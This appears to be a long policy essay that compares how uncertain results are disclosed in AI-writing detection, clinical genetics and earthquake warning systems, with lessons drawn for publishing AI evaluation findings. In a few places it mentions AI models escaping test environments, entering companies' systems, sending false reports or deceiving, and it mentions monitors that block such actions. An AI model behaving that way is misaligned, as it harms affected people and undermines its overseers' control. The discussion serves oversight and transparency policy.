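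Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which involved AI, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2025. The university disputed the figures. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, as well as any case that rested on Turnitin's detector alone. One nursing student waited about six months to be cleared, while she was applying for jobs with a transcript that read "results withheld". The university dropped the detector in March 2025.

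Turnitin probably protected some students from unfounded suspicion by replacing scores below 20% with an asterisk. A teacher who sees "12% AI" may become suspicious, although the company has little confidence in the number. Hiding the number also does very little harm to an innocent student. If another detector flags her essay, she can still point out that Turnitin attributed less than a fifth of it to AI. Measuring the benefit would require comparing accusations before and after the change.

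But the asterisk doesn't help students who wrongly score above 20%, and they are more likely to face a hearing. To defend themselves, they need to see the score, know how often the detector is wrong about writing like theirs, and have a way to test it. If the detector also flagged essays a student wrote before ChatGPT existed, for example, she would have good evidence that it misjudges her style. Turnitin normally shows its AI report only to staff, so she would need their help even to see the full report.

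Restricting access to text-watermark detectors creates the same imbalance. Anthropic's list of eligible users includes regulators, police, the media and educational organisations. A university could therefore test an essay for Claude's watermark, but the student who wrote it could not. Opening the detector to every student would let cheats rewrite their essays until the watermark disappeared. Instead, the university could test samples chosen by an accused student and show her the results, which would take only a few queries.

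A false flag can also help the accused. In a legal case in Georgia, a video used as evidence against protesters was flagged as AI when the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed it. The experts traced the flag to blurred sections and a red circle added to highlight part of the picture. Both sides needed to see the flag and the explanation. Without the explanation, the defence might have persuaded a court to reject the video for a bad reason. The defence also needed the raw result to check whether the blurring and the circle explained the flag.

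## What does medical testing show about withholding uncertain results?

Turnitin hides its least reliable scores even from trained staff. Genetic laboratories have long had to decide whether to report uncertain results, because they often find a change in a patient's DNA and can't tell whether it causes disease. Researchers have followed up many thousands of these findings and studied what patients did after hearing about them. Some doctors withhold uncertain results because patients may misunderstand them, and others because the news may cause distress. These concerns require separate evidence, since a patient can understand a result and still find it upsetting.

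### Five classes of genetic variant

A genetic variant is a point where someone's DNA differs from a standard reference sequence. Each person has about 5 million, and nearly all are harmless. In 2015 two American professional bodies published a scale that sorts variants into five classes, from "benign" (harmless) to "pathogenic" (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle. In a survey cited in *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, 62 of 65 laboratories used the scale.

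Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues (2024), in *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024*, explain how British laboratories should apply the scale. Scientists add points for evidence that a variant causes disease and subtract points for evidence that it doesn't. A very strong piece of evidence in favour is worth eight points, and the weakest kind is worth one.

| Class | Chance that the variant causes disease | Points | Does it go in a British report? |
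|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | Above 99% | 10 or more | Yes |
| Likely pathogenic | Above 90% | 6 to 9 | Yes |
| Uncertain significance | 10% to 90% | 0 to 5 | Generally only if well supported and further tests could raise its class |
| Likely benign | Below 10% | −1 to −5 | No |
| Benign | Below 0.1% | −6 or lower | No |

Sean Tavtigian and colleagues worked out in 2018 how such evidence translates into probabilities. In their system every variant starts with a 10% chance of causing disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and each point roughly doubles the odds. With $n$ points, the odds are

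$$\frac{1}{9}\times 350^{\,n/8}.$$

A variant with no points therefore has a 10% chance of causing disease and one with five points has about an 81% chance, yet both are labelled "uncertain". The label also covers both variants with conflicting evidence and variants with almost no evidence. The committee behind the 2015 scale called the 90% cut-off "arbitrary".

### Which patients hear about uncertain variants?

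American laboratories commonly report uncertain variants when a patient has symptoms. About a third of reports from multigene panels (tests that examine many genes at once) include one, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). In this guidance, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends reporting uncertain variants that fit the patient's symptoms. A patient with a diseased heart muscle is much more likely than a healthy person to have a harmful variant in a heart gene. The laboratory may also need the family's help to learn more, because many harmful variants occur in only one family. If a sick child has a variant that neither parent carries, for example, that is evidence that the variant caused the illness.

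The College generally advises laboratories not to report uncertain variants in people without symptoms. Two people can therefore have the same variant and the same evidence, but only the one with symptoms will be told. This advice depends mainly on the base rate and on what the recipient could do next, not on how well they understand probability.

British guidance is stricter. Durkie and colleagues recommend that laboratories generally report an uncertain variant only if it has strong support and further tests could reclassify it as "likely pathogenic". Otherwise, the report should say that the laboratory has not identified a genetic cause and that the patient may still have a genetic disease. They call the weaker variants "potentially confusing if included in the report". None of the disclosure schemes for AI evaluations has a rule like this for withholding results because readers may misunderstand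 them. The rule also keeps results from some experts, because the laboratory sends its report to the doctor who ordered the test.

A team of doctors and scientists can make exceptions to withholding uncertain results, for instance when a treatment might help. Patients with certain forms of inherited diabetes respond well to low doses of a particular drug, so a doctor may try it before the laboratory is sure about the patient's genetic variant. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* (2025) notes that British laboratories differ on whether to report uncertain variants in RET, a gene linked to an inherited thyroid cancer, although most report them in diagnostic tests.

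British and American experts disagree most directly about how much detail to give. Laboratories in both countries can divide uncertain variants into high, middle and low groups. Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend printing the group on the report so that doctors know which variants deserve attention, while Durkie and colleagues want laboratories to leave it off. Both want to prevent misreading, but neither cites an experiment that compares how readers interpret the two kinds of report.

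Mighton and colleagues surveyed 828 people, mostly doctors, genetic counsellors and laboratory staff. The 36 patients and patient representatives generally favoured reporting uncertain genetic variants in more situations than the professionals did. These 36 came from advocacy organisations, so they may want more detail than most patients do.

Some doctors are especially reluctant to report uncertain variants during pregnancy. In interviews for *Dealing with uncertain results from chromosomal microarray and exome sequencing*, professionals in Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands said they did not report them to expectant parents. Those who withheld these results often wanted to spare parents unnecessary anxiety. More recently, *Is There Potential Clinical Utility in Reporting Variants of Uncertain Significance* (2026) described a less absolute practice in England. An expert team there decides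 whether to tell the parents about an uncertain variant if it fits the abnormalities seen in the fetus and needs little more evidence to be classed as likely to cause disease.

### How uncertain variants turn out

Most uncertain genetic variants that laboratories later resolve turn out to be harmless. Jacqueline Mersch and colleagues (2018) followed results from one commercial laboratory that had tested 1.45 million people for inherited cancer risk. The laboratory had found 26,670 different uncertain variants and reclassified 2,048 of them (7.7%). It moved 1,867 down to benign or likely benign and 178 up to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. In newer work, Mighton and colleagues put the share of reclassified variants that move down at 75% to 95%.

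A patient who takes "uncertain" to mean fifty-fifty will therefore probably overestimate the danger. But these studies can't establish the true odds for all uncertain variants, because the laboratory in Mersch's study never resolved 92% of its uncertain variants, and those may differ from the ones it resolved.

Dividing uncertain variants into groups predicts outcomes better than the single label "uncertain" does. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, combined records of 151,368 variants from four American laboratories. Uncertain variants in the low group were nine times as likely to move toward benign as toward pathogenic, and none became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Those in the high group were only 1.4 times as likely to move toward benign as toward pathogenic. One of the laboratories leaves the low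 group off its reports on inherited cancer unless the doctor asks for it. The results support that policy but don't prove that the low group is harmless, because laboratories had assessed most variants only once.

Results that sound nearly certain can also change. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* (2024) reassessed 1,425 variants from patients tested for inherited heart disease. The number classed as likely pathogenic fell from 226 to 77, while the number classed as pathogenic rose only from 63 to 81, so most of the variants that left the "likely pathogenic" class were probably downgraded.

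Other people can still study a variant that a laboratory withholds from a patient. Mighton and colleagues urge laboratories to submit every variant they interpret to ClinVar, a public database, even if they leave it out of the patient's report. Laboratories can then combine observations from many families. AI evaluators could similarly pool unresolved flags if they first removed private or dangerous details.

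### Do uncertain variants lead to unneeded surgery?

The main fear about uncertain variants is that patients will treat them as harmful. Some women with a harmful variant in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene have both breasts removed because their risk of another cancer is high, but an uncertain variant is not a reason for that operation.

Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed 666 women in Georgia and Los Angeles who had early breast cancer and had taken a genetic test. They estimated how often a typical patient would have both breasts removed after each result:

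| Test result | Higher risk before the test | Average risk before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful variant | 80% | 85% |
| Uncertain variant | 43% | 51% |
| No harmful or uncertain variant | 34% | 42% |

The gap of nine percentage points between the last two rows could be due to chance, because only 9% of the women had an uncertain variant. The bottom row shows that many women chose the operation without a worrying genetic result.

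Nunez, Govind and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results*, found a clearer difference at one centre in Florida. All the women in their study could have had a smaller operation that removes only the tumour. Of the 91 women with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (15%) with a negative result. The abstract mistakenly gives these rates as 39.7% and 24.8%. Those figures are the shares of women with an uncertain variant among those who had the larger operation and those who had the smaller one, so even specialists can confuse the two kinds of rate.

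By contrast, *Multicenter Prospective Cohort Study of the Diagnostic Yield and Patient Experience* found that patients with an uncertain variant had preventive surgery about as often as those who tested negative (2.3% and 2.4%), while the rate was 16% among those with a harmful variant. All three studies were observational, so differences in age, family history or medical advice could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one.

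Patients can remember a result correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* describes interviews with 17 patients who had an uncertain variant. They recalled that the result was uninformative, yet 77% interpreted it as harmful, and half of those had risk-reducing surgery within a year. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that evaluators checking whether readers understand a caveat should ask them what they would do, as well as what they remember.

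Kurian and colleagues also surveyed 377 surgeons. Half of those who treated few breast cancer patients, and about a quarter of those who treated many, said they managed patients with uncertain BRCA variants the same way as patients with harmful ones. Telling only the surgeon would therefore not reliably prevent unneeded operations, and the patient would have less chance to question the advice. If the problem is that people read too much into weak results, the British approach of having laboratories withhold them is more likely to work than sharing them only with doctors.

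### Can patients cope with worrying results?

The REVEAL trials tested whether people could cope with learning that they had a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene makes the disease more likely, but many carriers never develop it. When the trials began, doctors had no proven way to prevent Alzheimer's, so some feared that telling people about their risk would cause distress for no benefit.

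In a trial that Robert Green and colleagues published in 2009, 162 healthy adults who had a parent with Alzheimer's disease received counselling and an estimate of their own risk. Researchers randomly chose some of them to learn their APOE result as well. Over the following year, average anxiety and depression scores were almost identical in the two groups. Among those who learned their result, people with ε4 reported more distress about the test than people without it.

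The trial is good evidence against a general ban on disclosure, but its participants had volunteered and been carefully prepared. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* explains that the second and third REVEAL trials excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, who might have been the most vulnerable. The gene test was also accurate. Participants were uncertain about their future, whereas someone with an uncertain variant doesn't know whether the finding means anything.

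Group averages can hide individual reactions. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers* includes a separate study of 76 people who learned their APOE result. After one month, eight of the 27 with ε4 said they felt depressed, and after ten months four still did. None of those without ε4 felt depressed at either point, and most felt relieved. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* also describes evidence that learning about the gene can worsen people's view of their own memory and their scores on memory tests, harms that questionnaires about anxiety would not detect.

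The ε4 result has since become more useful. *CONNECT 4 APOE* (Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors now commonly test for ε4 before prescribing newer Alzheimer's drugs, because carriers face a higher risk of side effects. A policy of withholding the result because nobody could act on it would need to be updated as treatments changed.

### Seeing results before the doctor calls

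Since April 2021, a federal rule has required American health systems to give patients immediate electronic access to nearly all their test results. The rule largely ended a system in which experts saw results first and many hospitals delayed those they expected to upset or confuse patients, such as biopsies that might show cancer.

Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 patients and carers at four American medical centres. Almost all (95.7%) wanted to keep getting results immediately, even before their clinician had looked at them, including 95.3% of those whose latest results were not normal. But 16.5% of people with such results felt more worried after reading them, compared with 5.0% of people with normal results.

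The extra worry may have come from the bad news itself. The survey had no comparison group that heard similar news from a doctor first, so it can't show how much worry a delay would have prevented. Only 18.8% of the people invited took part, and most participants were white and well educated. A clinician had also told most of them why they needed the test, so the strong preference for immediate access might be weaker among people who received a result without preparation, as the public would with a surprising AI finding.

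Some patients prefer to wait for their test results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (2026) describes a Dutch system that lets patients set their own delay, and most chose a delay of one day. Some later shortened it because they wanted time to prepare for an appointment. Parents of children with cancer preferred to hear about abnormal results from the doctor. A hospital can meet both preferences by letting each patient choose, but an AI developer can't publish a finding only to people who want to know.

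### Prenatal blood tests

Companies have released the results of blood tests in pregnancy without the information needed to interpret them. These tests examine fragments of placental DNA in the mother's blood and work well for Down's syndrome. In a study of 15,841 women by Mary Norton and colleagues (2015), about 81% of positive results for Down's syndrome were correct.

Companies then added much rarer conditions to their tests. If a condition affects 1 pregnancy in 20,000, a test with a false positive rate of only 0.1% gives about 20 false alarms for every real case. In January 2022, *The New York Times* examined tests for five rare conditions caused by small missing pieces of chromosomes and found that positive results were wrong about 85% of the time. Ten of the 17 brochures it reviewed never mentioned false positives. Some were for doctors, so the omission could mislead experts as well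 as patients.

That April, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that some women had ended pregnancies based on these screening results alone. A follow-up test, such as one on fluid from the womb, can usually show whether the fetus has the condition, though it carries a small risk of miscarriage. A company that reported "positive, but most results like this are wrong, and you need a second test" would have given patients a much better basis for a decision. Withholding the result would have prevented false alarms, but it would also have kept the few parents with a true positive from seeking confirmation.

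### The 23andMe case

23andMe sold genetic tests directly to the public. In November 2013 the FDA ordered it to stop marketing its health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate. The agency worried that a false alarm about BRCA mutations could lead to unnecessary surgery, that a falsely reassuring result could lead someone to ignore a real risk, and that customers would change their medicines without consulting a doctor. 23andMe stopped giving new customers health reports but continued to sell ancestry results and provide raw genetic data.

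The FDA later let the reports return in stages. In February 2015 it authorised a test that tells people whether they could pass on Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The company had checked the test's accuracy and tested whether 302 people, chosen to resemble the American population, could understand the instructions and results. The agency concluded that people often don't need a medical professional to get their own genetic information. In 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions, including Alzheimer's disease, and in 2018 it authorised a report on three BRCA variants.

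The BRCA report still needed a prominent warning. It covered only three of the more than 1,000 known harmful BRCA variants, and those three occur mainly in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. A customer with none of the three could still have a high risk of cancer. The FDA allowed the company to report the result directly to customers, but told them not to use it for treatment decisions without a confirmatory test.

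Stephany Tandy-Connor and colleagues (2018) retested variants that patients had found in raw data from consumer genetic tests, and 40% were false positives. Those patients had sought confirmation because something looked worrying, so the figure doesn't apply to raw data in general. Still, giving people all the raw data served them less well than giving them a result whose accuracy and wording someone had tested. AI evaluators could follow the same sequence for results intended for the public by checking the measurement, testing the explanation on ordinary readers, and then publishing both.

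### Where the parallel breaks down

A patient has a personal claim to a result about her own body, and may need it for decisions that nobody else should make for her. Members of the public have no such claim to every alert from an AI company's monitor. The people with the most similar claim are those the finding directly concerns, such as a customer whose agent sent a false report or a company whose systems a model entered. The medical evidence is a stronger argument for telling these people than for publishing every alert.

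Letting an expert see a result first is also safer in medicine than in AI. A doctor knows the patient's history, has professional and legal duties to the patient, and can lose her licence for serious misconduct. An AI developer has customers and investors to consider, and may have no relationship with the people its model puts at risk. Vetted outside experts may be more independent, but they don't automatically owe the public the kind of duty a doctor owes a patient.

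Doctors can often order a confirmatory test before anyone does something irreversible. AI evaluators can rerun a model and inspect more transcripts, but they may have no equivalent of a biopsy for deciding whether the model meant to deceive. If a rule restricts a finding until someone confirms it, the finding could therefore stay restricted indefinitely. Confirmation can be slow even in genetics. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* (2019) reports a median of 3.55 years before laboratories reclassified a variant. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period.

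## What do earthquake warnings show about separate public and expert alerts?

Seismologists usually find out within seconds or days whether an earthquake alert was right, while geneticists can wait years to learn whether an uncertain variant is harmful. Seismologists also send different messages to the public and to technical users, so their experience shows how separate alerts work in practice.

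An early warning goes out after an earthquake has begun and reaches people or machines seconds before the strong shaking. A forecast gives the chance of a future earthquake, usually a small chance over several days. Japan issued both after an earthquake off its north-eastern coast on 8 December 2025. The national weather agency sent a public warning 4.1 seconds after instruments detected the first waves, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. Nearly three hours later, after studying the earthquake in detail, the agency advised that a larger one might follow.

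### Who receives an early warning

An earthquake sends out fast, weak P-waves and slower, stronger S-waves. P-waves travel at about 7 km per second and S-waves at about 4, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Earthquakes and Tsunamis*. The S-waves therefore take about 25 seconds to reach a town 100 km from the source. Instruments near the source take some of that time to detect the P-waves, and computers take a little more to estimate the shaking, so towns very close to the source may get no warning.

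The Japan Meteorological Agency sends the public a warning and sends technical users a message it calls a forecast. Its thresholds use the Japanese intensity scale, which measures shaking at a particular place from 0 to 7 and splits levels 5 and 6 into lower and upper halves. The agency issues a forecast when it expects an intensity of at least 3, which most people indoors would feel, or a magnitude of at least 3.5. It issues a warning when it expects an intensity of at least lower 5 somewhere, enough to frighten many people and knock dishes off shelves. The warning covers every area where the agency expects 4 or more. Both messages also have thresholds for the slow swaying of tall buildings.

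The US Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert, which covers California, Oregon and Washington. The *FAQ* from California's emergency services office (Cal OES) gives ShakeAlert's minimum thresholds as of June 2021. The intensities are on the Modified Mercalli scale, where III is weak shaking, IV is light and V is moderate.

| Recipient | Minimum magnitude | Minimum intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a compatible phone, through government emergency alerts | 5.0 | IV |
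| People who have downloaded an alert app | 4.5 | III (users can choose) |
| Android users, ordinary notification | 4.5 | III to IV |
| Android users, alert that fills the screen | 4.5 | V |
| Institutions with sirens or loudspeakers | 4.0 | III |
| Automatic controls on trains, valves and lifts | 4.0 | III |

Companies need a licence to build products on the American data. They must show that their alerts reach at least 95% of users within five seconds, and must plan how to train those users. These requirements test competence but don't keep the information secret. Anyone can download an app with a lower threshold than the government's emergency alerts, and in Japan anyone can install one that receives the technical messages. The tiers spare most people minor alerts but let anyone choose to see them, whereas people outside the trusted tiers of the AI schemes usually can't choose to see more.

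One Japanese guideline does depend on whether the recipient understands uncertainty. Intensity estimates can be off by about one level. According to NERV, which makes a disaster-alert app, the guidelines for alert services recommend against showing users the exact intensity and the seconds left before shaking arrives, but users who understand the system's errors and limitations may choose to see both. None of the AI schemes has a similar tier that ordinary people could enter by learning how the numbers can be wrong.

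The Japan Meteorological Agency also withholds some tsunami measurements because people may misread them. The first wave is often not the largest, so a report of 20 cm could persuade someone to go home before a wave of several metres arrives. While a serious tsunami warning is in force, the agency replaces small measurements with "Information pending". It still tells people to leave for high ground, and it gives the height once the wave is large enough. This restriction is much narrower than keeping a result among experts, because the public still gets the warning and the instruction. The missing number would have made both less effective.

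### Why a train can brake on weaker evidence

The agency sends the technical messages quickly, even when it has little data, and updates them as more arrives. It generally issues a public warning only once. A machine can act on a rough first estimate and adjust a second later, but a person who has just taken cover under a table can't do much with a series of revised numbers.

Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If $p$ is the chance of strong shaking, $C$ is the cost of acting and $L$ is the loss that acting would prevent, the rule is to act when

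$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If slowing a train costs $1,000 in delays and would prevent $1 million of harm in strong shaking, the operator should slow it whenever the chance of strong shaking is above 0.1%. A phone alert to millions of people does more harm than slowing a train, because it may startle drivers, interrupt surgery and make people less willing to respond next time. The public alert therefore needs stronger evidence, even if the people who receive it understand the risk.

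The published thresholds are based on the expected strength of the shaking, not the system's confidence. The two are related, because early estimates are rough and a system that waits for a high estimate will alert people late. USGS's *Phase 1 Technical Implementation Plan* explains that giving people enough time before strong shaking means alerting them at a lower predicted level. Some of them will then feel only a slight tremor. A high threshold, on the other hand, can miss strong shaking. In an example from the Japan Meteorological Agency, a predicted intensity of 4 triggers no public warning, but the actual shaking reaches upper 5.

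By the same rule, Anthropic's monitor can block a suspected escape from a test environment before anyone has checked the alert, because a false alarm there wastes little more than some of an agent's work.

### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones received the alert through the government's emergency system, the MyShake app and their own operating systems. In a letter to the USGS, members of Congress wrote that it reached people hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). They acknowledged that the agency had quickly removed the alert, but asked how the system determines when to send one.

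USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. Combining data from several stations normally protects the system against one bad instrument, but here three of the five shared a fault. Repeated AI tests have a similar weakness when the same biased grader marks them all.

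The software's safeguards against such signals failed. In January 2026 the USGS was still working on changes to how it recognises false triggers. Its engineers have to reduce false alarms without slowing the system down, because waiting even 30 seconds for an expert to check each alert would make most alerts useless. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more but missed 12 others that caused some shaking.

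### Reassurance in L'Aquila

Forecasters have more time to consult experts, but they can rarely give a high probability of a large earthquake. They must therefore decide what to tell the public when the probability is low. Italian officials faced this decision in L'Aquila, a city in a region long known for earthquakes.

Small tremors became more frequent there in January 2009. Residents felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how a local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, added to the alarm with predictions based on radon gas. At least two of these, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. The city also had its strongest tremor up to then, of magnitude 4.1, on 30 March.

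The national Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its expert advisers, the Major Risks Commission, for the next day. The experts concluded there was no reason to call a series of small earthquakes a "sure precursor" of a strong one. According to Science Chronicle (2016), they had raised the possibility of a major earthquake without claiming it was certain.

The public heard a more comforting version. Shortly before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television reporter that the tremors were a favourable sign because they were releasing energy. The interview aired after the meeting. British ministers had offered similar reassurance about BSE (mad cow disease).

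At 3:32 am on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck the city. It killed more than 300 people, injured at least 1,500 and forced more than 65,000 from their homes. Two smaller shocks had come a few hours earlier. Some bereaved families said their relatives would normally have gone outside after such shocks, but had stayed indoors because of the official reassurance.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his written reasons, Billi faulted the seven for failing to analyse the danger properly and for ignoring a 1995 paper that forecast a major earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015. He rejected the view, held by many scientists, that he had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reports that he also criticised their "conscious and uncritical" part in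 a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of Civil Protection. In 2016 a court acquitted Bertolaso in a separate trial.

An appeal court cleared the six experts in November 2014. Its judges called Billi's reasoning "uncertain and fallacious", according to a news report reposted on the blog Volcano Madness (2015). They ruled that the experts could not be blamed for saying the tremors gave no reason to think the risk had risen. Many seismologists dispute that scientific claim because the risk can rise after such tremors. The prosecutor argued that the experts should at least have objected to the idea that the tremors were safely releasing energy.

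The appeal court cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the judges cleared him over 16 deaths but upheld his conviction over 13 others. Italy's highest court confirmed both outcomes in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The final rulings therefore punished an official for false reassurance, and punished no one for failing to predict the earthquake or for giving the public an uncertain warning.

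The experts had been more careful than their spokesman, but residents could not see that. An AI company could create the same problem by sharing an uncertain finding only with vetted experts while a press officer tells everyone else there is no cause for concern. The experts would need to be both able and obliged to correct the public statement.

### Publishing small probabilities

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked ten geoscientists from nine countries how it should use earthquake forecasts. In their 2011 report, Jordan and colleagues distinguish a prediction, which states that an earthquake will or won't happen, from a forecast, which gives a probability. They found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes days or weeks ahead. Forecasts are still informative because one earthquake makes others more likely. The chance of a large earthquake can rise by orders of magnitude,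 though it usually stays below 1% per day.

These forecasts are hard to communicate because the chance of a large earthquake can rise sharply and still be low. If a run of tremors raises it from 1 in 100,000 per day to 1 in 1,000, the danger is 100 times greater than usual, but 999 times out of 1,000 no large earthquake will happen that day. An official who can only say "danger" or "no danger" will either raise hundreds of false alarms for each real earthquake or miss the real one. Jordan and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no prediction based on such a forecast always contains less information than the forecast. A monitor's flag likewise leaves out information if the developer publishes it without the score and the base rate.

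Jordan and colleagues recommended giving the public open, authoritative and timely information about short-term earthquake probabilities. Experts would review the forecasting models, test them against past and future earthquakes, and compare them with simpler methods. Jordan and colleagues also wanted governments to set alert thresholds in advance by weighing costs and benefits, so that officials wouldn't have to invent a policy during a crisis.

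One argument for publishing was that silence leaves room for rumours and unofficial predictions, as had happened with Giuliani's. Another was that people increasingly expected authorities to share any valid information about a raised risk. According to the report, however, short-term forecasts had not yet been shown to help civil protection much more than long-term ones, which already guide building codes. None of the six countries it reviewed had a full national system of regularly updated forecasts. Italy, New Zealand and the United States have since built systems for short-term forecasting.

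AI evaluators can publish results regularly, as seismologists do, but they would find it harder to give probabilities because they have nothing like the decades of earthquake records that seismologists use to test their models.

### Two advisories in Japan

Japan tells the public about a possible great earthquake even when the risk is small. Such earthquakes strike the Nankai Trough, off Japan's southern coast, roughly every 100 to 150 years. When the Japan Meteorological Agency detects something unusual there, a committee of experts assesses it, and the agency publishes the result. After an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary, the agency can issue an alert asking people who couldn't escape a tsunami in time to leave early. Worldwide, another very large earthquake has followed within a week in about 1 in 12 such cases. After an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, that has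 happened in only 1 in several hundred cases, and the agency issues a weaker advisory.

It issued that advisory for the first time on 8 August 2024. A similar system for the northern coast began in December 2022, because a magnitude 7 earthquake had preceded the 2011 disaster by two days. The first northern advisory, on 9 December 2025, covered 182 municipalities, according to Jiji Press' *Many in Japan Urged to Stay Ready to Evacuate after Aomori Quake* (2025).

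| | Nankai Trough, August 2024 | Hokkaido and Sanriku, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Magnitude 7.1 | Magnitude 7.5 |
| Chance of a far larger earthquake within a week | 1 in several hundred (about 0.4%) | About 1 in 100 |
| Instructions | Continue daily life; recheck preparations | Continue daily life; recheck preparations; be ready to evacuate immediately |
| What happened | No great earthquake | No great earthquake |

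At the time, the government put the chance of a great Nankai earthquake at 70% to 80% over 30 years, or roughly 0.1% in an average week, so the August figure was about four times the normal risk. Some experts doubted that the risk had risen much. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024), in *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, noted that similar shocks had struck the same area about every 30 years, probably without setting off a great earthquake.

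Many people overestimated the August risk. In *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, Ohtani and Hayashi surveyed 3,200 people less than a week after the advisory ended and analysed the 2,800 responses from the seven prefectures most at risk. About 30% said they had thought the chance of a great earthquake within the week was 50% or more. In all, 63% put it at 10% or more, which is at least 25 times the official figure. A year earlier, 62% had expected such an advisory to mean at least a 50% chance, so understanding had apparently improved.

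Hindsight may explain part of that improvement, because respondents already knew that no great earthquake had followed. A University of Tokyo survey during the advisory found that about three-quarters of people in the affected areas expected an earthquake, though most of them did not expect a large one. The agency and the newspapers had repeatedly given odds of one in several hundred. Publishing the number did not ensure that people absorbed it, as studies of the phrase "very likely" in climate reports suggest.

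Overestimating the risk did not make most people do much about it. In Ohtani and Hayashi's survey, 27% checked their stocks of food or fuel and 23% checked their emergency kit. Only about 5% slept in a safer part of the house, which costs nothing, and 25% did nothing. This may be partly because people were told both that the danger had risen and that they should carry on as usual. Ohtani and Hayashi suggest simply asking people to strengthen their preparations as much as they can without disrupting daily life. They would also drop "megaquake" from the advisory's name, since the word sounds like a prediction.

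The advisory also disrupted businesses and travel. Some beaches closed, railways slowed or cancelled trains, and the prime minister called off a trip to Central Asia. NDTV reported that in Kochi prefecture alone, people cancelled at least 9,400 hotel bookings during a busy holiday period, costing hotels about 140 million yen ($948,000). No comparable total seems to exist for the December advisory.

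A rough calculation shows how the advisory could still be worth such costs. Officials have estimated that the worst Nankai earthquake would cause more than 220 trillion yen of damage, so a 0.4% chance of it represents an expected loss of about 880 billion yen. If the advisory led to preparations that prevented a thousandth of the damage, its expected benefit would be about 880 million yen, before counting any lives saved. But Kochi's hotels account for only part of the cost, most large earthquakes would do less damage than the worst case, and with so little preparation, the advisory might not prevent even a thousandth of the damage.

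Residents seem to accept the trade-off. About 74% of Ohtani and Hayashi's respondents wanted the agency to issue such advisories again, and most of that group wanted them explained better to the public. Another 20% wanted advisories only when the risk was higher, and 5% wanted none. However, the respondents were ordinary residents, and hotel owners might have answered differently.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

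Manabu Hashimoto, a Japanese seismologist, told The Japan Times (2024) that regular advisories could disrupt people's lives and make them complacent. If he is right, publishing many uncertain findings could leave the public less prepared for a real danger.

Some of the strongest evidence for this fear comes from American tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties with the share of recent warnings in the area that had been false. They estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where that share was one standard deviation higher. The study was observational, but it measured deaths and injuries rather than what people said they would do.

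However, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that a false alarm about one hurricane had little effect on residents' decisions about the next. They surveyed coastal residents of South Carolina, whom officials had ordered to evacuate before Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in 1996. Both hurricanes struck North Carolina instead. People can follow a hurricane's path for days and see why the forecast changed, but a phone alert about an earthquake that never happened gives them much less information.

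The number of false alarms may matter less than the information given with each warning. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, and reducing it slightly made no clear difference. They made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when it included the probability of freezing. The volunteers were playing a game with repeated feedback, so this benefit could be smaller for a rare danger.

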